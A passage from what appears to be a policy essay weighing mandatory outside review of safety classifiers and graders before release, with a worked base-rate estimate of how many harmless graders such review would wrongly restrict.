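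The third position is to *review all safety-relevant graders*, including broad safety classifiers, before anyone publishes them. Petropoulos and colleagues object that the decision to release an open model rests solely on its developer's judgement, without shared standards. They don't ask for a review of every grader, but their objection applies to graders too. A developer who has trained a classifier to flag talk of weapons may not know whether it has also learned to recognise good instructions for building them. A review might find this out before the classifier is published.

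The burden of review depends on how rare hazardous graders are. Suppose developers submit 1,000 graders a year and five are hazardous. If reviewers catch 90% of the hazardous ones and wrongly restrict 5% of the rest, they will restrict about 54 graders, of which roughly 50 are harmless. Many of those would be safety tools that small companies need. Reviewers could release most of them after a second look, but the companies would have to run without them until then. Requiring a short form for every grader, and a full review only for those that raise a specific concern, would greatly reduce the burden. It would also bring this position close to the second one, with the important difference that an outsider would check the developer's claim that a grader is harmless.
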